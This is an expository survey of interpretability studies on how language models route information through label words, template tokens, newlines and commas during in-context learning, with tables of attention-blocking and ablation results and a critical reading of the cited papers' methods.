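A label word that cannot attend to earlier positions loses access to the "Sentiment:" just before it as well as to the review, so its state may no longer show that it is an answer. This could explain the block's effect even if the content of the review does not. Wang and colleagues print one case from the news task that fits this explanation. Without the block, the model favored "World" among the four topics, and its five most probable next words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the block, it still favored "World" among the four,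 but its five most probable next words were a newline, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", none of which is a topic.

### Attention to a label and the model's answer

Wang and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how strongly the final position's attention to the label words correlated with the model's answer. This score is the probability that attention to a label is higher in a random case where the model chose that label than in a random case where it did not, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over the four tasks, the score came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both models, while the shallow layers added very little.

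This correlation could arise even if the information read from the label words doesn't affect the answer. If the final position already encoded positive sentiment from the new review alone, a head that attends to related words would still attend to "Positive".

Wang and colleagues also changed the attention instead of only observing it. An attention head computes a query vector $q$ from the state at the position it is updating and a key vector $k$ from the state at each position it may attend to. The better the two match, the larger the weight. For label words $p_i$ and $p_C$ and vectors of length $d$, the ratio of the weights from the final position is

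$$\log \frac{A(p_i)}{A(p_C)} = \frac{q \cdot (k_{p_i} - k_{p_C})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Two labels with similar keys therefore get similar attention, and a model might confuse them. On TREC, the distances between the keys identified the pair of question types that GPT2-XL confused most, descriptions and entities.

The formula looks like a logistic regression without its constant term, so Wang and colleagues added one. They multiplied each weight $A(p_i)$ by $\exp(\beta_i)$, with a separate $\beta_i$ for every label word, head and layer, and trained only these numbers on four extra examples per class. GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.90 to 68.64 percent. Putting the extra examples into the prompt as demonstrations instead lowered it from 51.90 to 46.87 percent.

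| Task | Guessing | One demonstration per class | After re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 61.28 | 90.07 |
| TREC | 16.7 | 57.56 | 60.92 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 73.32 | 81.94 |
| EmoC | 25.0 | 15.44 | 41.64 |

SST-2 and EmoC account for 82 percent of the total gain. On EmoC the model started below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, and on SST-2 it started not far above chance. A model that does worse than guessing probably favours one wrong label, and a trained constant for each label is a good way to correct that. The experiment shows that attention to the label words can steer the answer, but the method would probably also work if the state at "Positive" held only the word "positive".

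### Keeping only the states at labels and template

The compression test is the strongest evidence in the paper. Because information moves only forwards, the states at the label words do not depend on the new review. Wang and colleagues could therefore run the demonstrations once, save the states at chosen positions in every layer, discard the rest, and place the saved states in front of each new review. When they saved only the states at the label words, the model ranked common words such as "the" above the labels, so they also saved the states at the template tokens, the fixed text around each demonstration ("Review:" and "Sentiment:").

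| What comes before the new text | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT2-XL label loyalty | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J label loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90 | 100 | 56.82 | 100 |
| Saved label and template states | 45.04 | 79.47 | 55.59 | 89.06 |
| The same label and template words as plain text | 38.77 | 51.05 | 40.83 | 53.45 |
| Saved template states and random non-label states | 39.96 | 48.96 | 31.51 | 49.03 |
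| The same, best of 20 random sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 52.34 | 71.10 |

GPT-J lost 1.23 points of accuracy with the saved states and 15.99 with the plain text. The label and template words are the same in both conditions, but the model had processed the demonstration texts when it computed the saved states. These states must therefore contain information from the demonstrations that the model can use, which neither the saliency scores nor the attention correlation could establish. GPT2-XL lost 6.86 points with the saved states. Random guessing would average 29.2 percent over the four tasks, so GPT2-XL kept about 70 percent of its margin over guessing and GPT-J about 96 percent.

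The advantage over plain text reflects the label and template states together, since the colon of "Sentiment:" also comes after the review and its state was saved too. Later ablations found that other tokens can matter as much as labels. The random sets separate the two effects better because they keep the template states and replace only the label states. On GPT-J, the best random set came within 3.25 points of the label words. Wang and colleagues had picked that set because it agreed most often with the full model, which made the comparison demanding. The label words still did better, but a lucky choice of ordinary words from the demonstrations can do nearly as well. The random sets are also at a disadvantage because they don't contain the names of the labels that the model is supposed to choose from.

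Wang and colleagues repeated the blocking test and the attention correlation on one larger model, LLaMA-33B, using the letters "A" and "B" as labels for film reviews. GPT2-XL and GPT-J do no better than chance with labels this arbitrary. LLaMA-33B reached 83.0 percent accuracy with eight demonstrations per class and showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the compression test on LLaMA-33B, and they tested only classification tasks.

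### The token just before the label

Later work places part of the gathering at the punctuation before the label word rather than at the label word itself. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets. To find which position's hidden state best represents the meaning of a demonstration's text, they compared hidden states with sentence vectors from a separate model built for that purpose, checking whether the same texts were close neighbours in both. The token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:", gave the best match, and the label words matched poorly. In Llama 3 70B, the match at the token before the label improved up to about layer 28 of 80 and stayed high.

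According to Cho and colleagues, information about the text first collects at the colon, attention heads then copy it to the label word, and the final position retrieves it from there. Two findings support the copying step. The state at the label word becomes more similar to the colon's state just after the colon's representation stops improving, and a simple classifier trained on the states at colons can identify the class of the text from the states at label words, even when the label is wrong. These heads copy from each token to the next throughout a text, not only at labels.

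Cho and colleagues then disconnected each step in Llama 3 8B, which had 68.55 percent accuracy with four demonstrations. The last column shows the effect of cutting as many random links.

| Links cut in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| New text to the final token | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Token before the label to the label word | −3.42 | −0.18 |
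| Label words to the final token | −10.22 | −0.06 |
| For comparison: no demonstrations at all | −17.90 | |

Cutting the final token off from the label words removed 57 percent of the demonstrations' benefit, so the rest must arrive by other routes. Copying into the label word, the step that connects the colon to the anchor hypothesis, accounts for only 3.42 points. Cutting the demonstration texts off from their colons did more harm than leaving out the demonstrations, so some of that damage probably comes from disrupted states rather than missing information. Cho and colleagues call their three steps dominant but acknowledge bypasses, including one directly from earlier colons to later ones.

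Whether the colon is needed at all depends on how one removes its contribution. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 on prompts that separate each input from its answer with a tab. They replaced what passes along an attention link with what would have passed along it in a prompt with the same separators but random words, rather than setting the link to zero. The later token still received the information that a separator was there, but nothing about the real input from it. When they did this to all links involving separators other than the last one, Gemma-2 2B with ten demonstrations lost between 3 and 8 points on four tasks and gained 2 on the fifth. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

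Bakalova and colleagues conclude that a direct link from the input to its answer is largely sufficient in their prompts, and that zeroing may do harm by hiding the template from the model. The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues' blocking test. But the templates differ, with a tab in one and the phrase "Label:" in another, and Bakalova and colleagues caution that this may explain the disagreement.

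### Where the route through the answers falls short

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the route is enough, not just whether it matters, on five tasks whose answers are mostly not class labels, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense. They kept only three kinds of link: from each input to its own answer, from the answers to the final position, and from the new input to the final position. This setup is close to the pure form of the anchor hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations.

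| Task | 2B, all links | 2B, answer route | 2B, with links between answers | 27B, all links | 27B, answer route | 27B, with links between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Athlete to sport | 91 | 80 | 82 | 97 | 86 | 89 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 61 | 89 | 80 | 87 |
| Capitalising a word | 99 | 55 | 97 | 100 | 34 | 90 |

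The answer route alone is nearly enough for copying, but it does badly on capitalisation, and even worse in the larger model. Letting each answer attend to earlier answers recovers most of the lost accuracy. For capitals in the 2B model, links from each input to the next were also necessary, and accuracy reached 80 percent with both kinds of neighbouring link. The states at the answers therefore contain information from other demonstrations as well as their own.

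This context between demonstrations matters most when single examples are misleading. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs, such as "put", have the same form in both tenses and so look like examples of copying. Gemma-2 2B still got 95 percent right, but only 56 percent with the answer route alone. Separators also mattered more here, since removing their links reduced accuracy to 85 percent.

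They also tested what information the states at the answer tokens pass on. Replacing it with information from other correct demonstrations of the same task did not hurt accuracy. When the replacement came from demonstrations with wrong pairings, such as France with London and Canada with Beijing, the model failed in four of the five tasks. In those four tasks, the final position takes the relation between input and answer from the answer tokens, not the particular words. In the fifth task, which matched athletes with their sports, accuracy stayed above 90 percent of its normal level even with wrong pairings, as long as the words were still athletes and sports.

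Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a competing account, in which the model compresses all the demonstrations into a single vector that guides its answer. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, compared the two ideas in LLaMA-7B with interchange interventions. They used rules that no single demonstration can reveal, such as answering 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. They copied states from a normal prompt into one whose demonstrations had random answers. With strings made of two letters, the model got 78 percent right on the normal prompt, where chance is 50 percent. Copying one averaged task vector from the final position gave 61 percent. Copying the states at the answer positions gave 66 percent, which restored a little over half of the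 normal prompt's margin above chance.

Results on the other rules were similar, except that the averaged task vector was slightly better for sorting single digits, with 62 percent against 60. For country capitals, both methods worked, but in different layers. The useful information seemed to be at the answer positions in earlier layers and to gather at the final position in later ones. The two accounts may therefore describe successive stages of one process.

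### Label tokens in newer models

When labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", a model cannot answer from the meaning of the label word. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, used such labels to look for the heads that read label positions in Llama-7B and GPT-J. They found twelve in each model, six that raise the probability of "foo" and six that raise that of "bar". Their main result, a fall in accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 percent when they disabled these heads, averages only the cases where they disabled the heads for the correct label. When they disabled the heads for the wrong label, accuracy rose to about 99 percent. These heads clearly deliver labels to the final position, but a model that can no longer output "foo" will also score well whenever the answer is "bar". Yu and Ananiadou took the gathering step from Wang and colleagues and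 did not test it.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested gathering and reading separately in three recent open models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the opposite class and left its label unchanged, which lowered the model's preference for the original answer by 2.87 nats. Running the original prompt with only the label tokens' keys taken from the changed prompt reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. The label token's state therefore holds the class of the preceding sentence, and little else about that sentence affects the answer.

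The label token's keys determine how much attention it gets, and its value vectors determine what heads copy from it. Gao and Gao found the identity of the label mainly in the values. About ninety heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B compare the class of the new sentence with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match. Transferring the outputs of only twenty of these heads from the changed prompt reproduced about 60 percent of its effect in Qwen3-4B, about half in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B. Bakalova and colleagues found no such preference for similar demonstrations in Gemma-2. Matching makes sense for a task with two classes, but the capital of one country is little help in predicting the capital of a similar one.

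For classification with arbitrary labels, both parts of the anchor hypothesis hold in these newer models, but the label tokens receive the class in later layers than the hypothesis proposes. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the effect of the changed sentence ran through the label tokens in layers 7 to 20, and the first seven layers contributed almost nothing. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that write the class into the label tokens are also in the middle layers. If older models work in the same way, blocking the first five layers may have removed something other than the class of the review, such as the information that a label follows "Sentiment:".

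The number of demonstrations also matters. With arbitrary labels, the model retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Gao and Gao traced this to a signal that indicates whether any label has occurred twice. Without this signal, the reading heads attend to the first token of the prompt. Most of Wang and colleagues' experiments also used one demonstration per class, but with meaningful labels.

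When labels are meaningful words, their meaning provides a second source of information. To separate its effect from that of the demonstrations, Gao and Gao gave the models the same prompts with "animal" and "food" as labels, once correctly assigned and once swapped. In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats to the preference for the right label and the meaning of the words contributed 2.52, so almost half of the preference did not come from what the label tokens had gathered. Both contributions were larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, but that of the demonstrations grew more, reaching 3.90 nats compared with 2.85 for word meaning. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, the same heads still did most of the retrieval. All of these results come from tests with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations.

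When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, the chain has no label words where information can collect. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) estimates how much information passes through each token of such a chain on its way to the answer. The tokens with the highest estimates were typically punctuation marks, newlines, mathematical operators and recurring variable names, spaced at fairly regular intervals. Preventing later tokens from attending to the top 20 percent strongly affected the final answer. The researchers selected these tokens for their estimated influence on the answer, so the test supports the estimates more than it shows that punctuation as a class is special.

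## Template words and stopwords in few-shot prompts

In Wang and colleagues' compression test, the states at the label words were not enough without those at the template tokens. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of token in a few-shot prompt, including stopwords in the demonstration texts, contributes to the answer.

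### Sorting the tokens of a prompt

Their news task starts with an instruction to classify articles as World, Sports, Business or Technology. A demonstration might then consist of the line "Article: Shares of the airline fell on Monday." and the line "Answer: Business", followed by an empty line. Its tokens belong to these classes:

| Class | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|
| Template | "Article", "Answer", both colons, the newlines |
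| Stopword | "of", "the", the full stop, the newlines |
| Content | "Shares", "airline", "fell", "on", "Monday" |
| Label | "Business" |

The preposition "on" counts as content in the news task because the stopword list for that task has only seven entries: "the", "into", "of", "and", the comma, the full stop and the newline. Bai and colleagues used only stopwords that also occur in the instruction because they assumed that a few tokens hold most of the information that affects the task. The article "a" is therefore content in the news task but a stopword in the task of sorting questions by type, which has a different instruction. As a result, the content class includes many function tokens.

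A token is performance-critical, in their terminology, if the model's accuracy depends directly on the hidden states at that token. They measure this for a whole class of tokens $T$ in two ways:

$$\text{gain}(T) = A(L \cup T) - A_0, \qquad \text{loss}(T) = A(\text{all}) - A(\text{all} \setminus T)$$

$A$ is the accuracy when the new text can attend only to the demonstration states in the brackets, $L$ is the label states, and $A_0$ is the accuracy without demonstrations. The gain measures how much the class raises accuracy on its own, apart from the labels, and the loss measures how much accuracy drops when the class is removed but everything else is available. A performance-critical class has a large gain and a large loss.

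In a representation-level ablation, Bai and colleagues prevent the positions in the new text from attending to the chosen positions in the demonstrations. The instruction and the labels stay visible throughout. The experiment uses four demonstrations per prompt and six classification tasks: news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), film reviews (SST-2), question types (TREC), and two tasks about whether one statement follows from another (RTE and CB).

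### Showing or hiding one class of states

Llama 2 7B averaged 36.0 percent over the six tasks without demonstrations and 70.7 percent with the full prompt. The table gives the gain and loss for each class in percentage points:

| Class | Gain when only these and the labels are visible | Loss when these are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Stopword | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| Template | 31.3 | 32.8 |

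Template words are clearly performance-critical by this definition. Stopword states recover about two thirds of the 34.7 points that the demonstrations add, but removing them barely lowers performance when everything else is visible. Judged by this drop alone, content words would matter slightly more than stopwords.

The small gain for content is the average of some very large changes. When the model could see the content and label states, accuracy rose from 0 to 53.2 percent on CB but fell from 50.2 to 0.9 percent on the news task. Always naming the same topic would give about 25 percent on the news task, so at 0.9 percent the model was almost certainly not answering with a topic. Accuracy in these experiments depends on whether the model names a category as well as whether it picks the right one, and a class of states can affect whether it names one without holding any information about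 the articles.

Bai and colleagues found the same ranking in translation, where target-language sentences took the place of the labels. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. From English to French, Llama 7B scored 11.8 with only the content states visible, 30.2 with only the stopword states and 35.5 with only the template states. Hiding either the content or the stopword states left the score at 35.4, while hiding the template states reduced it to 31.1.

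The gains are measured against an imperfect baseline, because hiding all the demonstrations in a prompt is not the same as leaving them out. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.3 70B. Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy from 58.3 percent to 55.9 percent, and preventing the final token from attending to them raised it to 59.3 percent. The one-point difference between hiding the demonstrations and leaving them out is small and comes from a single model in a compressed format. Earlier positions in the new text could also still attend to the demonstrations and pass information to the final token. Bai and colleagues' method avoids this by restricting attention from all of the new text.

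### Newlines and redundant storage

The newline belongs to both the template class and the stopword class, and the main experiments hide it whenever they hide either class. An appendix repeats the hiding experiments with the newlines left visible. (The results caption states the opposite, but the higher accuracies fit the description in the text.) The table shows the accuracy loss in points under each condition, where a negative loss means accuracy rose.

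| Model | Stopwords and newlines hidden | Only other stopwords hidden | Template and newlines hidden | Only rest of template hidden | Content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 9.9 | −0.2 | 23.8 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 7B | 9.1 | 0.9 | 37.6 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 13B | 2.4 | 0.2 | 31.5 | 17.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama 33B | 4.3 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 0.4 | 32.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
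| Llama 2 13B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the seven models, hiding the template lowers performance by 30.7 points if the newlines are hidden too and by 8.5 points if they stay visible. When the newlines are visible, hiding commas, full stops and words such as "the" and "of" lowers performance by at most one point. In most of the models, this is no more than the drop from hiding the content.

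The combinations also explain how a class can be nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. In Llama 2 7B, hiding the stopwords and newlines lowers the score by 2.5 points, and hiding the template words and colons lowers it by 7.7. Hiding both groups lowers it by 32.8 points, compared with the roughly 10 expected if they held separate information. Each group can apparently supply most of what the model needs when the other is missing, much like the comma and the article that each held a full copy of "Peru". This pattern appears in all seven models.

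Redundancy would also explain why changing one position often has little effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) replaced the state at the last token of the demonstrations with the average state from prompts for a different task, trying each of the model's 28 layers. The intervention failed at every layer, and the paper attributes in-context learning to output templates distributed over the prompt.

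What the newlines and the template words store in duplicate may be quite simple. The following table lists what Llama 2 7B could see besides the labels, with "ordinary stopwords" meaning all stopwords except the newline:

| Visible states | News task | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Content and ordinary stopwords | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Content, ordinary stopwords and newlines | 69.8 | 63.0 |
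| Ordinary stopwords and newlines | 49.0 | 59.4 |
| Template, including newlines | 81.1 | 67.3 |

On the news task, making the newlines visible raised accuracy from 0.9 to 69.8 percent, so the model must have gone from rarely naming a topic to usually naming one. A newline's state might cause this change by marking where an answer begins or ends, even if it holds no summary of the preceding article.

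The first two rows are suspiciously similar. For Llama 2 7B the accuracies are identical to the first decimal on four of the six tasks, and for OpenLlama 3B on all six, although an example in the appendices shows "the" and the full stops hidden in one condition and visible in the other. Similar results are plausible because hiding the newlines in both conditions removes the biggest difference between them. But identical averages over several sets of demonstrations and hundreds of test cases are implausible unless ordinary stopwords have practically no effect. They do have an effect in Llama 7B, whose accuracy on the news task was 32.4 percent in the first condition and 20.8 percent in the second. Google's Gemma-3 4B has a similar coincidence. On all three tasks, its results with only the template visible match its results with only the content hidden to within two decimals, and those conditions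 also differ only in the ordinary stopwords. Some of the runs may have used the same mask by mistake.

Another inconsistency appears in a larger run, which used up to 5,000 test examples per task. Bai and colleagues report that this changed the results by less than 1 percent, but with the template hidden, Llama 7B scored 64.3 percent on the news task in the larger run and 20.8 percent in the main one. It scored 64.5 percent in the run with visible newlines, so the larger run probably left the newlines visible too. The large losses from hiding the template therefore depend on how the paper treats newlines, and it does not seem to treat them consistently.

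### The contribution of the labels and the length of the stopword list

Because the label states stay visible in every condition, the gain for a class always includes what the labels contribute. A fairer baseline would show the labels alone. An earlier version of the study, *Analyzing Task-Encoding Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), has this comparison for OpenLlama 3B:

| Visible demonstration states | Average accuracy |
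|---|---|
| None (no demonstrations) | 19.5 |
| Labels | 51.8 |
| Labels and content | 34.3 |
| Labels, stopwords and newlines | 53.2 |
| Labels and template, including newlines | 56.9 |

The stopwords add 33.7 points over the prompt without demonstrations, but only 1.4 over the run with labels. The template adds 5.1, and the content states make the model worse. If the newlines remained visible in the run with labels, they may account for part of its 51.8 percent, but the ordinary stopwords would still add very little.

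Bai and colleagues also hid the labels and kept only the other template states. On the news task, Llama 33B still reached 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with 80.5 with the labels visible. They conclude that label words are not the only anchors. However, the news task's instruction names all four topics and stays visible, so the model can get them without the demonstrations. Hiding the labels lowered accuracy much more on other tasks, from 75.2 to 31.0 percent on DBPedia and from 80.0 to 23.8 on CB. The results were also erratic. On film reviews, the model scored 17.3 percent without the labels, but 88.9 percent when the colons were hidden as well.

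Within the template, the words just before the label matter most. With the labels visible, Llama 7B averaged 70.9 percent with the whole template, 64.5 without input words such as "Article", 60.4 without output words such as "Answer", and 64.0 with only the colons hidden. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that information about a demonstration collects just before its label, although the output words may also matter because they signal that an answer follows.

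Class size cannot explain why content tokens do so badly, because content is the largest class. With the Llama vocabulary, four demonstrations contain on average about 221 content tokens, 45 stopword tokens and 53 template tokens. Bai and colleagues also gave the models equal numbers of randomly chosen states from each class, along with the labels. With ten states, Mistral 7B averaged 58.0 percent for content, 70.8 for stopwords and 76.3 for the template, and 67.6 when the ten came from all classes. The three classes ranked in the same order for Llama 2 7B. Newlines complicate the comparison here too. Each demonstration in the news task has three, so four demonstrations have 12 newlines among roughly 43 stopword tokens, and a random ten would include about three of them.

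A longer stopword list did not make the class more useful. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with punctuation and the stopword list from NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit, which has well over a hundred words, including "not". With only these states and the labels visible, Llama 7B averaged 55.9 percent, compared with 56.7 for the short list, and Llama 33B averaged 73.2, compared with 72.3. These runs also hid the token that marks the beginning of the text, so small differences are hard to interpret. But if many other function words had held important information, the longer list would probably have produced a clearer improvement.

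### Hiding content states and deleting content words

The best evidence that content information moves into other tokens comes from comparing the two kinds of ablation. In the token-level ablation, Bai and colleagues delete the content words from the demonstrations. The example article becomes "of the ." and its answer is still "Business", so no state in the prompt can contain anything about airlines or shares. When they hide only the states of the content words, the model has already processed the article, and the states at the colon, the label and the newline may contain information from it.

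Llama 7B averages 74.8 percent with the full prompt, 72.8 with the content states hidden and 54.9 with the content words deleted. The total loss from deletion therefore splits into two parts:

$$74.8 - 54.9 = \underbrace{(74.8 - 72.8)}_{2.0} + \underbrace{(72.8 - 54.9)}_{17.9}$$

Performance drops by 2.0 points when the new text cannot attend directly to the content states. The other 17.9 points, or 90 percent of the loss, are a benefit that the content words provide even without direct attention to their states, so this benefit must have reached the answer through the states at other tokens.

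| Model | Full prompt | Content states hidden | Content words deleted | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

Llama 7B is the most consistent, with a difference of at least 10 points on every task. In Llama 33B, a 33-point difference on CB accounts for more than half of the average. The difference is negative in three cases. OpenLlama 3B, for example, scored 40.6 percent on question types with the content words deleted and 27.6 percent with their states hidden, but it did badly on that task even with the full prompt.

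The difference measures aggregation only if deletion does no other harm. But even a model that had stored nothing about the article's content might do worse because a demonstration whose article reads "of the ." looks wrong. Replacing the article with an ordinary one on another topic would avoid this problem. Gao and Gao's experiment with swapped sentences did something similar, and it supports aggregation at label tokens in newer models.

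The comparison also doesn't show which tokens collected the information, since the labels, template and stopwords all remained visible. With the labels and template but not the stopwords, Llama 7B scored 70.9 percent, only 1.9 points lower than with all three. Most of the 17.9 points could therefore have come through the labels, template words and newlines. Bai and colleagues conclude that models tend to aggregate information in performance-critical tokens rather than in content tokens. This remains an inference, because their experiment doesn't measure how much content tokens gather from one another.

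Deleting the stopwords had almost no effect. Llama 7B scored 74.4 percent without them, 0.4 points below the full prompt, and the other three models changed by less than one point. Hiding the stopword states had lowered Llama 7B's score by 9.1 points when the newlines were hidden too, and by 0.9 points when they were not. As with the deleted comma in the Peru example, the remaining positions may hold whatever the stopwords would have held. Deletion can therefore miss a role that hiding reveals, although ordinary stopwords have only a small role by either method.

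Deleting the template words from a few-shot prompt makes their role in storing context look larger than it is. When Bai and colleagues removed these words from both the demonstrations and the new text, keeping the labels and newlines, all four models scored 0 percent. Restoring only the last token of the prompt returned accuracy to its original level, so the models had mainly lacked a signal to produce a label. When the researchers removed the template words only from the demonstrations, average accuracy ranged from 17.4 percent for OpenLlama 3B to 63.0 percent for Llama 33B.

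### Meaning, repetition and structure

Bai and colleagues propose that template tokens become critical to performance because of what they mean, how often they recur and how they divide the prompt. To test the role of meaning, they either swapped the template words, so that "Answer:" came before the article and "Article:" before the label, or replaced each word with a random string, such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:", that stayed the same in every demonstration. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

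| Model | Original template | Swapped words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 |

The smallest model loses little accuracy, but Llama 7B falls to 15.5 percent. Random guessing among the permitted labels would average about 30 percent, so Llama 7B must often have given answers outside that set.

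Random strings are a harsh test because they consist of unusual fragments. An experiment on repetition used ordinary words instead, and there meaning mattered much less. In one version, every article followed "dog:" and every label followed "cat:". In another, the words changed from one demonstration to the next, from "dog" and "cat" to "juice" and "wine" and so on. Two further versions did the same with suitable words, either keeping "article" and "answer" throughout or changing to pairs such as "input" and "output". The averages cover news topics, encyclopedia topics and question types:

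| Model | Unrelated words, changing | Unrelated words, repeated | Suitable words, changing | Suitable words, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 16.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 | 51.3 |
| Llama 7B | 6.4 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 13B | 4.4 | 51.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.5 | 71.5 | 38.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.7 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.3 | 55.4 | 18.1 | 56.3 |

Repeating "dog" and "cat" as template words worked better in all six models than using suitable words that changed from one demonstration to the next. Bai and colleagues suggest that without repetition the template states may not accumulate the necessary information. A simpler possible explanation is that when the new text ends in a word that has not occurred before, such as "easter:", no demonstration shows that a category should follow it. Hiding the states of repeated and unrepeated templates in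 turn would help distinguish the two explanations.

Bai and colleagues tested the role of structure at the representation level. They used a template of random strings, which had no meaning, and gave the models only one demonstration, so the strings could not recur across demonstrations. Llama 33B's accuracy was 44.8 percent when only the label and the colons were visible, and 54.5 percent when the strings were visible too. Accuracy rose from 22.7 to 35.5 percent in Llama 13B and from 28.2 to 37.5 percent in OpenLlama 3B, but stayed near 8 percent in Llama 7B. They conclude that the model uses the strings as delimiters between the parts of the prompt.

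These averages contain an error, or at least a remarkable coincidence, because the figures for film reviews and RTE are identical in every condition for all four models. The three models that could do the task also improved on news and encyclopedia topics separately, so the improvement does not depend on the doubtful figures. But using a single demonstration does not fully eliminate repetition. If the new text has the same template, each template string occurs again there, and an attention head can match it to the first occurrence whether or not the string works as a delimiter.

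## Erasing, swapping and keeping the activations at punctuation marks

In Bai and colleagues' few-shot prompts, hiding the states at commas and full stops made almost no difference as long as the newlines stayed visible. Those prompts had labels and template words where context could collect instead. The evidence for punctuation is stronger in running text, which lacks them. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a model stores part of a film review's sentiment at the commas, and that it misjudges many reviews when this information is removed from the commas. They use the field's usual term, activations, for the numbers inside a network, which here are mostly hidden states.

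### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues began with artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the hidden states at the adjectives and looked for a difference between positive and negative reviews. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_x$$

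$P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative reviews, and $h_x$ is the hidden state at the adjective in review $x$. The vector $d$ points from negative to positive, so the position of any hidden state along it gives a sentiment value. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the directions from the five methods had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them.

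The value depends on context as well as on the word. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. Between 78 and 100 percent of 27 such negated words changed sign between layers 1 and 10, depending on the method.

To remove sentiment from a state, one subtracts the part that lies along the direction. If $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, the new state is

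$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Directional ablation sets the sentiment value of each state to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to $\hat d$ unchanged, so a comma remains recognisable as a comma. It alters the state much less than setting the whole state to zero does.

### Removing sentiment from the commas

The main test used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The prompt included no worked examples, and the model had no extra training for the task. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained a comma and the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. The logit difference in the table is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers before it turns them into probabilities.

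| What they removed, in every layer | Drop in accuracy (points) | Above-chance accuracy lost | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at all tokens | 38 | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18 | 36% | 18% |
| Everything specific to each comma | 19 | 38% | 17% |
| Random directions at all tokens | under 1 | under 2% | under 1% |

With two classes, chance is 50 percent, so a 38-point drop removes 38/50, or 76 percent, of the accuracy above chance. Commas account for 36 of those 76 percentage points, which Tigges and colleagues describe as nearly half. By the logit difference, commas account for only 18 of 71 points, about a quarter. The two measures can disagree because accuracy falls only when the wrong answer's logit becomes higher than the right one's. Even a small loss of sentiment information at the commas can change the model's answer on a review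 it was undecided about.

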